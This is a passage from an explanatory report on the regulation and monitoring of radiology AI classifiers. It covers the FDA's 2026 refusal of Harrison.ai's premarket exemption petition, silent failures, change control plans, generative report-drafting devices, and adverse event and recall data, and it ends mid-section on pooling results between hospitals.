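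The chest radiologist Saurabh Jha made a similar comparison at a 2025 Radiological Society of North America conference. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha pointed out that pathologists don't recheck an automated white blood cell count. His side lost an informal poll by 31.6% to 68.4%.

Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but a classifier's scores can change with the X-ray machine, so a good trial result doesn't carry over to other hospitals as easily. A doctor who prescribes lithium also monitors its level in the patient's blood and can stop the drug, whereas a tumour missed by the software may give no sign until it has grown. Laboratories regularly run samples of known content through their blood analysers, which tests the whole process. Running old X-rays through a classifier tests the software but not the images coming from a new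 X-ray machine. London's position can accommodate much of this, because he wants to limit such systems to tasks for which tests have shown them to be reliable. His argument therefore supports clearing X-rays only where a hospital has tested the software and keeps testing it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, also rely on testing, but for a different reason. They argue that current explanations can't show whether an individual decision is right. A doctor has to guess what the network found in a highlighted area, and people tend to guess in the software's favour. Experiments by Chapagai and Jabbour support this argument. It is even stronger for cleared X-rays, because the software has found nothing to highlight and no doctor is looking at the screen.

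Validation measures performance only on the groups someone has thought to test. A shortcut can go undetected even in a test at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks by examining how the networks reached their scores. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanation methods as a tool for developers looking for faults. A safety case could use them in the same way, to find groups for the next validation test rather than to justify individual results.

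The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects both unexplained models and explanations added to them afterwards. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be the model itself. She therefore argues that developers should build models whose reasoning people can follow directly, and she disputes the common belief that such models have to be less accurate. She describes image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data. If a pneumonia network of this kind matched the letter in the corner of the film, a developer could see the match and remove that example before any patient was harmed.

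Rudin's evidence that interpretable models need not be less accurate is strongest for data in tables, such as age and previous illnesses, where each number already has a meaning. With images, people can see which example the network matched but not always which shared property produced the match. When used to clear X-rays, the network calls a chest normal if no part of it resembles any example of disease closely enough, so the explanation would be the same list of failed matches for a healthy patient and for one with an overlooked tumour. An interpretable model could still help a hospital investigate misses like Storey's 31 once it knew about them, for instance by showing that the training data contained no example of a tumour behind the heart.

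## The FDA's refusal to exempt radiology AI from premarket review

On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused to let established manufacturers sell certain new radiology AI products without its prior review. Harrison.ai, the Australian company behind Annalise CXR, had requested the exemption in October 2025 and offered closer monitoring after sale in return. In one of the main disagreements, the company said radiologists can readily see when such software goes wrong, while the FDA replied that, for an individual patient, they often can't know before the misdiagnosis happens.

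### What the FDA reviews before a sale

US law puts medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need. The software in the petition belongs to class II, for which the FDA sets requirements for each type of device, called special controls. A manufacturer normally has to send the FDA a notification, known as a 510(k), before selling a new class II device. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the manufacturer may sell the device only once the agency finds it "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market.

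Equivalence is a comparison with an older product, so it doesn't require proof that patients live longer or recover faster. The special controls do require evidence of performance, which for software that detects or diagnoses disease includes evidence that doctors read images better with it. According to the American College of Radiology, the FDA commonly recommends a reader study for this, in which several doctors read the same set of images.

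Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices by this route in 2025. By GigHz's count, the FDA authorised an average of 264 AI devices a year across all specialties from 2023 to 2025, compared with 1.8 a year from 1995 to 2014. Harrison.ai estimated that the product codes in its petition accounted for about 15% of all clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

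The petition concerned four types of computer-aided software:

| Type | What the software does | Earlier clearance the manufacturer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Moves urgent images up the queue | Triage |
| Detection (CADe) | Marks places that deserve a look | Detection, diagnosis or both |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Characterises a lesion, for example by how likely it is to be cancer | Detection, diagnosis or both |
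| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Finds lesions and characterises them | Detection, diagnosis or both |

A company with one clearance for software that marks lung nodules could therefore have skipped FDA review when launching software that rates breast lumps. It would still have had to meet the special controls, run a quality system and report harm. It would also have had new duties to monitor the product's performance after sale, let hospitals export its results, put the instructions in the user interface, and sell only to sites that train their staff. Users would have had to be qualified to interpret the images without the software.

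The government had already proposed exempting a range of devices, including AI software, from premarket review in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal that April for lack of scientific support, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports.

This time the FDA had to answer within 180 days of receiving the petition, or the law would have treated it as granted. The agency published the petition on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the submission date as 22 October, which means the agency answered 19 days before the deadline.

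### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai's first argument was that American patients wait longer than others for useful software. The company writes in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that radiologists in Sydney or London can use AI that detects hundreds of findings across chest X-rays and other examinations. Its own nine US clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and head CTs. It adds that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and that the country could be up to 42,000 radiologists short by 2033.

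In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI, co-founded by Pranav Rajpurkar of the CheXNet study, announced European certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. The company can't sell this product in the US, where it has clearance for triage software for the abdomen and pelvis.

The second argument was cost, because a manufacturer that wants to sell software for many findings may need expensive reader studies to support them. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the petition's complaint that companies respond by offering American hospitals a reduced version of their product. With the exemption, a manufacturer could have chosen a cheaper design, such as one study of many findings at once, which Harrison.ai considers closer to how radiologists work. Lunit, a competitor, supported the petition.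 Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes Lunit's view that repeating the review process for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety.

These drawbacks are real, but detecting more findings does not necessarily improve care. Harrison.ai's public statements describe what its software can find, but not how much patients benefited. The existing route also allows some products that detect several findings. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) describes lung nodule software cleared for ten findings in a single decision, though that is far fewer than the 124 that Annalise CXR's developers trained it to detect.

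The third argument was that radiologists would notice problems. The FDA may exempt a class II device if, among other things, users would readily detect any change that affects its safety before the change causes harm. The petition claimed that the software meets this condition because licensed radiologists look at the same images, and that routine testing would also help.

Radiologists can catch some of the AI's errors. The chest radiologists at Urbanside, for instance, rejected circles it had drawn around the ends of bones. But the AI draws no circle around a nodule it misses, so a radiologist notices that error only if she finds the nodule herself.

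### Failures that may be silent

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition, arguing that failures in radiology AI "may be silent" because the software keeps running while it misses a finding, delays a diagnosis or puts a patient in the wrong place in the queue. It also warned that many practices find that a model performs worse on their patients than expected.

A change in the software's accuracy would be hard to notice by looking at images. In a hypothetical hospital, 20 out of 1,000 X-rays a month show a certain disease. A software update lowers the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so it misses an average of four of these patients a month instead of two. Even if the radiologists find all 20 patients themselves and count the software's misses, there is about a one-in-five chance that they will count two or fewer in the first month after the update.

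In practice they would not find all 20. The experiment with British mammography readers suggests that the software may also make its own misses harder to notice.

The American College of Radiology (2026) pointed out that radiologists rarely interrupt their work to report the software errors they notice. When they disagree with the software, they simply write their own diagnosis in the radiology report. Each disagreement may look trivial to the radiologist, and nobody compiles them. The college therefore wanted manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry that compares a product's performance between hospitals.

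The college passed on its members' concerns about the petition but did not reject it outright, and it listed conditions under which an exemption might work. Members feared that the exemption would shift the checking of software to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. Large hospitals might cope, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. Members also feared that a company might seek clearance for a simple product only to qualify a complex one for the exemption.

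Another concern was that the public would know less about the software. The FDA publishes a summary of each product it clears, and these summaries are the main public source on how such products perform and where they are weak. Exempt products would not have had these summaries. The college asked instead for a public description of each product and summaries of how it performed after sale.

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. One opponent, RevealDx, sells radiology AI and had just obtained a clearance, so it may also have had a commercial reason to keep the review requirement. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cited older detection software for mammograms, which spread widely before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. A large study later found that the software did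 not improve cancer detection, and that some radiologists had lower sensitivity when they used it. This is good evidence that radiologists can use a poor tool for years without noticing, but weaker evidence for premarket review, because the FDA had approved such software before it went on sale.

### Why the FDA said no

In its 16-page answer, the FDA rejected the idea that one clearance proves a manufacturer competent to develop the next product. By Carey's account, the agency said a company that holds a clearance may not have experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device. Even if it does, it needs different expertise for a different disease. It has to collect images that represent the new patients, decide how many it needs and find a reliable way to establish who has the disease. The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis as one category, because testing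 whether software finds a lesion takes different methods from testing how well it scores a lesion a doctor has pointed out.

The petition presented its exemption as a route for experienced companies, but many companies have little experience of FDA review. Of the 740 companies on the FDA's list of AI devices, 502 have only one device there, according to GigHz. (The list covers all specialties, so the share among the companies that would have qualified may be different.)

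The agency supported its argument with figures from its own files. It looked at every 510(k) submission it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided software. It had put each one on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the manufacturer's performance testing or its results. Many of these manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software.

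Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It argues that if every manufacturer fails at first, the FDA should look at what it demands. The figures show that experienced companies don't submit what the agency wants, which undermines the petition's central assumption. But they can't settle the dispute, because they don't show how often a hold kept a dangerous product off the market. All the products counted were eventually cleared, so measuring what the holds achieved would require knowing how many manufacturers changed the software or narrowed its use, and how many only supplied a better analysis of the same product. Harrison.ai itself suggests that the FDA track how often companies drop findings in response to the agency's questions.

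The FDA also rejected the petition's proposal to replace premarket review with monitoring. Manufacturers would have assessed the risk of their own devices and decided how much monitoring was enough, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate their plans. The agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant such an exemption (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

The FDA reasoned that a radiologist can see at once when the software's output differs from her own reading, but may not learn that the output doesn't match the patient's actual condition until it has already contributed to a misdiagnosis. The agency gave the example of a screening mammogram. If the software marks a suspicious area, the patient often has to have a biopsy before the doctor can tell whether the alarm was true or false.

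This answer is about individual outputs, while the legal condition is about changes in the device. Radiologists could notice a change without knowing any single patient's true diagnosis, for instance if the number of flags doubled overnight. But the changes that matter most for safety, such as a few more missed cancers a month, hardly alter what a radiologist sees on screen.

### Performance evidence, not explanations

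In Carey's account, the FDA objected to missing or inadequate evidence of performance, not to the software's inability to explain its outputs. A manufacturer that doesn't know why its product misses certain fractures can still obtain clearance if the product does well enough in suitable tests, and a persuasive explanation would not make up for bad results.

The FDA's refusal makes premarket tests the main safeguard against errors that nobody can trace. The correct diagnoses are known in these tests, so errors can be recognized. Once the software is in use, the same error may look like a normal result. But a test only reveals problems in the kinds of patients and images it includes, so it can miss a shortcut like those in the COVID-19 networks.

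Explanations matter in other parts of US device law. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, finalised in January 2026, distinguishes programs whose reasoning a doctor can review independently from programs the doctor has to rely on. According to Mondaq, this distinction helps determine whether a program is excepted from the definition of a medical device. But the underlying law denies this exception to software that analyses medical images, so an image classifier would still need clearance even if it came with a perfect explanation.

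Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies. The American College of Radiology was open to this for exempt products, reasoning that their users could already interpret the images unaided. Dratsch's experiment is a reason for caution, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Testing the software alone shows how often it errs, but not how often doctors adopt its errors. Reader studies measure how doctors perform with the software, although doctors may behave differently in a study than at work.

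RSNA wants manufacturers to publish the history of every version and keep old versions available, which is the proposal most likely to help trace errors. If a hospital found that the AI had missed a fracture, it could run the same X-ray through the previous version. A correct answer from the old version would show that the update had caused the miss. The hospital still wouldn't know what was wrong with the new version, but it could go back to the old one while the manufacturer looked for the fault.

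### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA suggested that manufacturers could achieve part of what the petition sought with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes to the software, how the manufacturer will test them and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new 510(k).

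The developer of a hip fracture detector, for example, could plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 95% of fractures on each machine before any hospital receives it. The developer would need to show that the new version had passed this test, but not explain why the old version gave lower scores on a new machine.

How well this protects patients depends on what the plan measures. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 fractures, 50 of them in abnormal bones:

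| | Old version detects | New version detects |
|---|---|---|
| 950 fractures in ordinary bones | 855 (90%) | 893 (94%) |
| 50 fractures in abnormal bones | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90.0%) | 918 (91.8%) |

This update would pass under a plan that only requires overall sensitivity not to fall, even though misses among patients with abnormal bones rise from five to 25. A separate requirement for these patients would stop it, but the manufacturer would only know to include one if it already knew that they were a problem.

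RSNA supports these plans and wants the FDA to make them compulsory, since manufacturers now use them voluntarily and inconsistently. It also wants radiologists, not only manufacturers, to report changes in performance directly to the FDA. Harrison.ai welcomes the plans but says they don't solve its main problem, the evidence it needs to bring software that detects many findings to market.

### Software that drafts the report

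The FDA's approach is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of a score for each finding. Such software can draft a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. A classifier with nine scores can make a limited set of errors that a tester can count, but a draft report can omit a nodule, put it in the wrong lung, invent a comparison with an earlier X-ray, or describe a tumour correctly but make it sound harmless.

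In 2026 the FDA granted a Breakthrough Device designation to at least three AI products that draft radiology reports. Cognita Chest X-Ray was the first, in March. Aidoc's First Read received the designation in June (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the designation for its software in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

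A designation gives the manufacturer help with development and a faster review because the product might diagnose or treat a serious condition better than existing options. It isn't a clearance, so it doesn't allow the manufacturer to sell the product, and the FDA hasn't yet decided that the product works. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

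The technology behind these products can be cleared through the ordinary route if its task is narrow. That same month, DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software marks suspected abnormalities and doesn't write reports, so a tester can compare its marks with radiologists' marks.

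On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI in medical devices, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper contains 26 questions and sets no requirements. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by what form the software's activity takes and how independently it acts, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. Software that drafts a report for a radiologist to check line by line has little independence, but relying on the draft could still delay a patient's diagnosis by months if it omits a tumour. According to Mondaq, the agency also recognises automation bias as a danger, because people may trust text that sounds authoritative.

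Nobody can test every image and instruction that such software might receive, so the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach. The FDA (2026) says the approach is broadly inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. The software would first undergo standard tests, and the manufacturer would then confirm in clinical use or with patient data that it performs as intended. Possible competencies include medical knowledge, appropriate reasoning, consistent answers and refusing to answer when appropriate.

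The comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who recognises a fracture in an examination will almost certainly recognise one on an X-ray from another machine, so the examination can use just a few hundred questions. For software, success at one hospital is weaker evidence of success elsewhere, as the hip fracture detector's results at Stanford showed. The FDA made a similar point when it refused the petition, saying that good results on one task are little evidence of how software will perform on the next. If the agency adopts competency tests, it will have to decide how far good results on one set of tasks carry over to others, which Harrison.ai and its critics disagreed about.

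Testing the software's reasoning would also move the FDA closer to asking for explanations. But a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily describe how it reached its answer, and errors in that reasoning did not seem to make the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment more sceptical. A product could therefore pass such a test even if its explanations don't reveal its errors or help doctors catch them.

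Generative devices may also change without any action by the manufacturer, because many depend on a foundation model that another company may alter at any time. A change control plan is of little use if the manufacturer doesn't know about the change. The FDA lists new models, instructions and safety filters among the changes that could affect such a device and asks how manufacturers should handle them.

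It is still unsettled which of these models need FDA review. In August 2026, a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, the largest US radiology practice, petitioned the FDA to clarify when a model that interprets images and writes text becomes a medical device. According to RT Medical, one of the petition's questions is whether a company needs clearance for a model that it expects hospitals to finish training on their own data. If it doesn't, a hospital could use diagnostic software that no regulator has reviewed.

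### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a manufacturer of this kind of software applies to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify devices. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and performs as claimed, but not that it is equivalent to an older one. a2z's software for 182 findings is certified in Class IIb, the same class as ChestLink, but unlike ChestLink, it requires a doctor to review every scan.

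Pranav Rajpurkar says a2z tested each of the 182 findings separately against criteria it had set in advance. The FDA tends to want this kind of evidence too, so the European route doesn't necessarily mean weaker tests. The wider choice of products in Europe also doesn't show that Harrison.ai was right about safety, because silent failures would be as hard to notice there.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that come closer to requiring explanations. It treats medical AI that needs a notified body's certificate as high-risk. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and must disclose their accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which they may cause harm. Manufacturers must also design the systems so that a person can oversee them and disregard their output. The Act specifically requires that the people overseeing a system be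 able to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 August 2028. Until then, European device law applies. Even then, a manufacturer won't have to establish the cause of each wrong output. It could try to meet the transparency duty with heatmaps, but in the study by Chapagai and colleagues these did little to reveal errors. Reporting known weaknesses by type of patient or X-ray machine would probably help a hospital more.

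Great Britain accepts devices with a European CE mark, so manufacturers can sell radiology AI there without a separate review like the FDA's. Since June 2025 the UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has required manufacturers to monitor devices in use more closely. The agency also runs a programme, AI Airlock, to test with companies how existing rules apply to new kinds of medical AI. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. In England, the DCB0160 safety standard leaves much of the local checking to the hospital that buys the software. American radiologists feared that the FDA exemption would place the same burden on them.

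## What reports and recalls record after an error

Once a classifier is on sale in the US, the FDA depends largely on manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report what goes wrong. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The database was designed with hardware failures in mind, and it seems to contain few reports of wrong answers from image classifiers.

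### From a missed clot to a report

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and a large one can kill suddenly. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of a triage tool from the company Aidoc with radiologists' final reports for 30,678 CT scans, taken over two years in a US health system with 17 facilities. The reports recorded an embolism in 3,279 scans. The tool flagged 86.8% of these and missed about 430. It found 99.3% of the clots that straddle the fork of the main lung artery but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches.

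The radiologist is most likely to notice such a miss, because she reads the same scan. In all of these 430 or so cases a radiologist reported the clot, since otherwise it would not have counted as a miss. Doctors could then treat the patient, and nobody had an obvious reason to complain about the software. If the radiologist overlooks the clot too, doctors may discover the error only when the patient gets worse, and they will probably ask first why the radiologist missed it.

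*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors.

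A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended. A pump that stops has clearly malfunctioned, but a classifier that misses a clot may be performing as intended. Aidoc's tool had a sensitivity of 94.9% in the 499-case test behind its FDA clearance, so it should be expected to miss about one clot in 20. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%, when the patient turns out to be healthy. That result alone can't be called a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. If the device gave 100 patients that same estimate and only 30 were ill, something would be wrong with it, but a report about a single patient would not reveal this.

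The embolism tool has the same problem on a larger scale. It missed 430 of the 3,279 clots, but at the sensitivity measured for clearance it would have missed about 170. The extra misses, about 260, are the warning sign, but nobody can say which of the 430 they are.

These results may not point to a fault in the software either. Mansuri and colleagues caution that the patients, the scanning protocols and possibly the software version differed from those in the clearance test. The tool's specificity was 99.1%, which was also higher than at clearance, for which the paper gives both 94.0% and 90.1%. A higher threshold would produce both the lower sensitivity and the higher specificity, but the study doesn't establish that this was the cause.

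### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app together account for 63% of the reports, and neither reads medical images. Only two of the reports are filed under QAS, the FDA's product code for radiology triage software.

One triage tool missed about 430 clots at one health system in two years, and most of those misses probably didn't have to be reported, so two reports in 14 years are weak evidence that triage software rarely errs. Hundreds of reports are also weak evidence that a product is dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often each device is used. Babic and colleagues suggest that some manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting.

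Many reports also lack the details an investigator would need:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's own counts give 65% instead of 73% for AI devices in the second row.) The missing location matters especially for image classifiers, because their errors often depend on the hospital and its machines. Without it, readers of the reports could not tell whether five missed fractures came from one X-ray machine or from five different hospitals.

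Each report is classified as a malfunction (91%), an injury (9%) or a death (two reports). Both death reports concern blood glucose meters, and according to the reports, neither death was related to the device.

One injury report concerns HeartFlow, a service that analyses the heart's arteries. A patient had a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment after doctors found that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that one of its analysts had made a mistake and that the software was not at fault. An investigator counting injuries would still attribute this one to the AI.

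Reports have no event type for a classifier that has become less accurate over time or does worse on one group of patients. No one has to report a tool that doctors now ignore because it doesn't help them. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use. This would help only with changes the manufacturer knows about, and a hospital can replace an X-ray machine without telling the company whose software reads the images.

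### Reports without a cause

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation into injuries reported with AI devices. Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the about three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

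TruDi guides instruments and doesn't diagnose disease. Reuters cautions that the reports are unconfirmed and may be incomplete, and that the FDA doesn't intend them to determine causes, so AI's role is unclear. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. The rise in reports could be due to the AI, more operations or more thorough reporting.

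Another report alleges that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures" and associates them with the wrong body parts. This is closer to the kind of error an image classifier makes, but the report is also unconfirmed.

TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, put AI in diagnosis first on its list of ten patient safety concerns for 2026. ECRI warned of missed, delayed and incorrect diagnoses and said clinicians need training in what a system can and can't do. The ranking is a judgement about risk and doesn't count patients harmed. The failure to recognise and report harm is fifth on the same list. TechTarget also cites US government data showing that about half of all patient harm goes unreported. The share could well be higher for a classifier's errors, because staff first have to realise that the software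 was wrong.

### What recalls add

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a product or takes it off the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 79 of which (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. This early-recall rate is about twice that reported for all 510(k) devices, but it doesn't mean that manufacturers recall AI devices twice as often.

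Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to "diagnostic or measurement errors" and 44 to delayed or lost function. Lee and colleagues included devices of every kind and gave no separate figures for imaging, so the first category can't be read as a count of wrong diagnoses from medical images. They also left out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so the figures might omit a company that retrained a classifier after it missed too many fractures.

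Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide a better breakdown. They followed 903 devices up to August 2024:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 903 | 43 (4.8%) |
| Reviewed by the FDA's radiology panel | 692 | 30 (4.3%) |
| Standalone software, all specialties | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with equipment | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
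| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information on such a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The radiology devices include scanners with built-in AI, which manufacturers may recall for electrical or mechanical faults. Image classifiers are usually sold as standalone software, so probably no more than 14 of the 43 recalled devices were image classifiers, and some of those 14 may have had another purpose.

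Ren and colleagues also coded the problems that users and manufacturers described. "Output" problems, the nearest category to a wrong diagnosis, were reported for 26 devices, 10 of which were recalled. "Computer software" problems were reported for 38 devices (11 recalled) and usage problems for 31 (12 recalled). One device can appear under several codes, and a code doesn't establish why the manufacturer recalled the device. The "output" category also covers much more than classification errors. It would include a wrong laboratory measurement, for example.

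Reports gave little warning of recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries searched. The researchers matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches.

The study offers weak evidence for its main finding, that recalls were more likely when information about clinical studies was missing. The estimated risk was 1.39 times as high as with a study, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Devices known to have had no clinical study had three times the recall rate of those that had one, but the gap shrinks once the statistical model accounts for other features, such as whether the product includes hardware. For a typical radiology machine with AI and no reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7%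 with one, and the ranges overlap widely. Lee and colleagues found a clearer association, with odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, but their model did not adjust for whether a device included hardware.

### Comparing the software with the final report

Hospitals can monitor the software themselves instead of waiting for reports and recalls, but many do little monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the simulation study mentioned earlier, describes current monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. Fang and colleagues write that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored once it is in use.

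Asking doctors to rate each AI result is simple but can leave most results unrated. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) found that clinicians at one site rated 14.9% of the AI reports they received over 13 weeks. Of the 638 ratings, 78.1% were positive. It is not known whether clinicians agreed with the other 85% of reports, overlooked their errors or never opened them.

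Mansuri and colleagues used a more thorough method to study the embolism tool. A language model extracted the diagnosis from the radiologists' reports, which makes it possible to check tens of thousands of scans and find extra misses that can't be seen in individual reports. This method also shows which clots the tool tends to miss. Sensitivity fell from 89.7% for recent clots to 65.3% for older ones, a difference the researchers could not have seen from a few complaints.

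Comparing the software's results with the radiologist's reports can't reveal an error that both make. Suppose 100 patients have a clot and the software flags 80 of them. The radiologist confirms all 80 and finds ten of the other 20 herself. Her reports contain 90 clots, so the software appears to have a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, when the true figure is 80%. If she comes to rely on the software and finds only five of the 20, its apparent sensitivity rises to 94%. Automation bias would therefore make the software look better while making patients less safe. The comparison can also understate the software's accuracy, because a clot that the software flags and the radiologist overlooks is counted as a false alarm.

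Reports are also not always clear enough to serve as a standard. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, used nine language models to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the head on 29,766 CT scans from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed. They found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to tell whether there was a bleed. Some language models also mistook swelling of the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. Flanders and colleagues note that the radiologists who wrote the original reports could see the detector's results, which may have made the reports agree with the detector more often.

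Mansuri and colleagues excluded 9,812 of 40,490 scans (24%) because the report was inconclusive about a clot or described the scan as inadequate. The tool may well do worse on such scans, so the published 86.8% could be too favourable.

If software clears X-rays that no radiologist reads, there is no radiologist's report to compare its result with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests rereading a random sample and says that reporting adverse events is probably not enough on its own.

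### Watching what goes in and what comes out

A hospital can track images and scores without knowing any diagnosis. If a new machine lowered every score for edema, as happened at Stanford in the heatmap study, a chart of weekly scores would show the drop. An alert for unfamiliar scanner models could come earlier, before many patients were affected.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. It covers 17 algorithms developed there, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images, so the findings apply only partly to classifiers. The weekly number of runs fell to zero for two algorithms. One maps nerve fibres in the brain, and the system stopped sending it scans after staff changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan. Changes to the technical infrastructure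 cut off the other, which is for the prostate.

These were ordinary software faults that staff could trace and resolve. Cook and colleagues distinguish them from cases where the program finishes but gives an unhelpful answer. Counting runs can't detect unhelpful answers, so the clinic relies on staff to report or correct them. A chart of scores also wouldn't reveal one missed tumour, or even a few dozen, if the distribution stayed the same.

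### Asking other networks

Fang and colleagues compared a detector of bleeding in the head with five other networks. Disagreement with the detector can warn radiologists while they are still reading the scan. But all five networks shared 138 of the detector's errors and, judging by the paper's accuracy figures, 117 of these were missed bleeds. If a hospital had taken full agreement as a sign that the detector was right, it would have been wrongly reassured mostly about patients who needed treatment.

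Comparing the detector's output with that of other networks was more useful for checking positive results. Fang and colleagues calculated from old scans that, if 5% of patients had a bleed, a second look at the positive results that most of the other networks contradicted could have made the detector's positive results 38% more accurate, with false alarms in only 0.14% of cases. They assumed that radiologists would correct the errors pointed out to them. The experiments on wrong advice are a reason to doubt that radiologists always would.

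The need for labelled scans is another obstacle. Fang and colleagues trained their networks on up to 18,370, and the benefit of adding more began to level off only at around 10,000. A hospital would need a new set for every finding it wanted to check. Once the networks exist, however, the hospital could also track each month how often they agree with the product. A sudden change would suggest that the product's performance has shifted, but would not show whether the cause is the patients, the scanner or an update.

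### Pooling results between hospitals

A single hospital may need years to collect enough cases of a rare error. Suppose it sees five patients a year with a certain kind of fracture and the software misses the fracture in three of them. That could be bad luck, but 120 misses among 200 such patients at 40 hospitals could not be.

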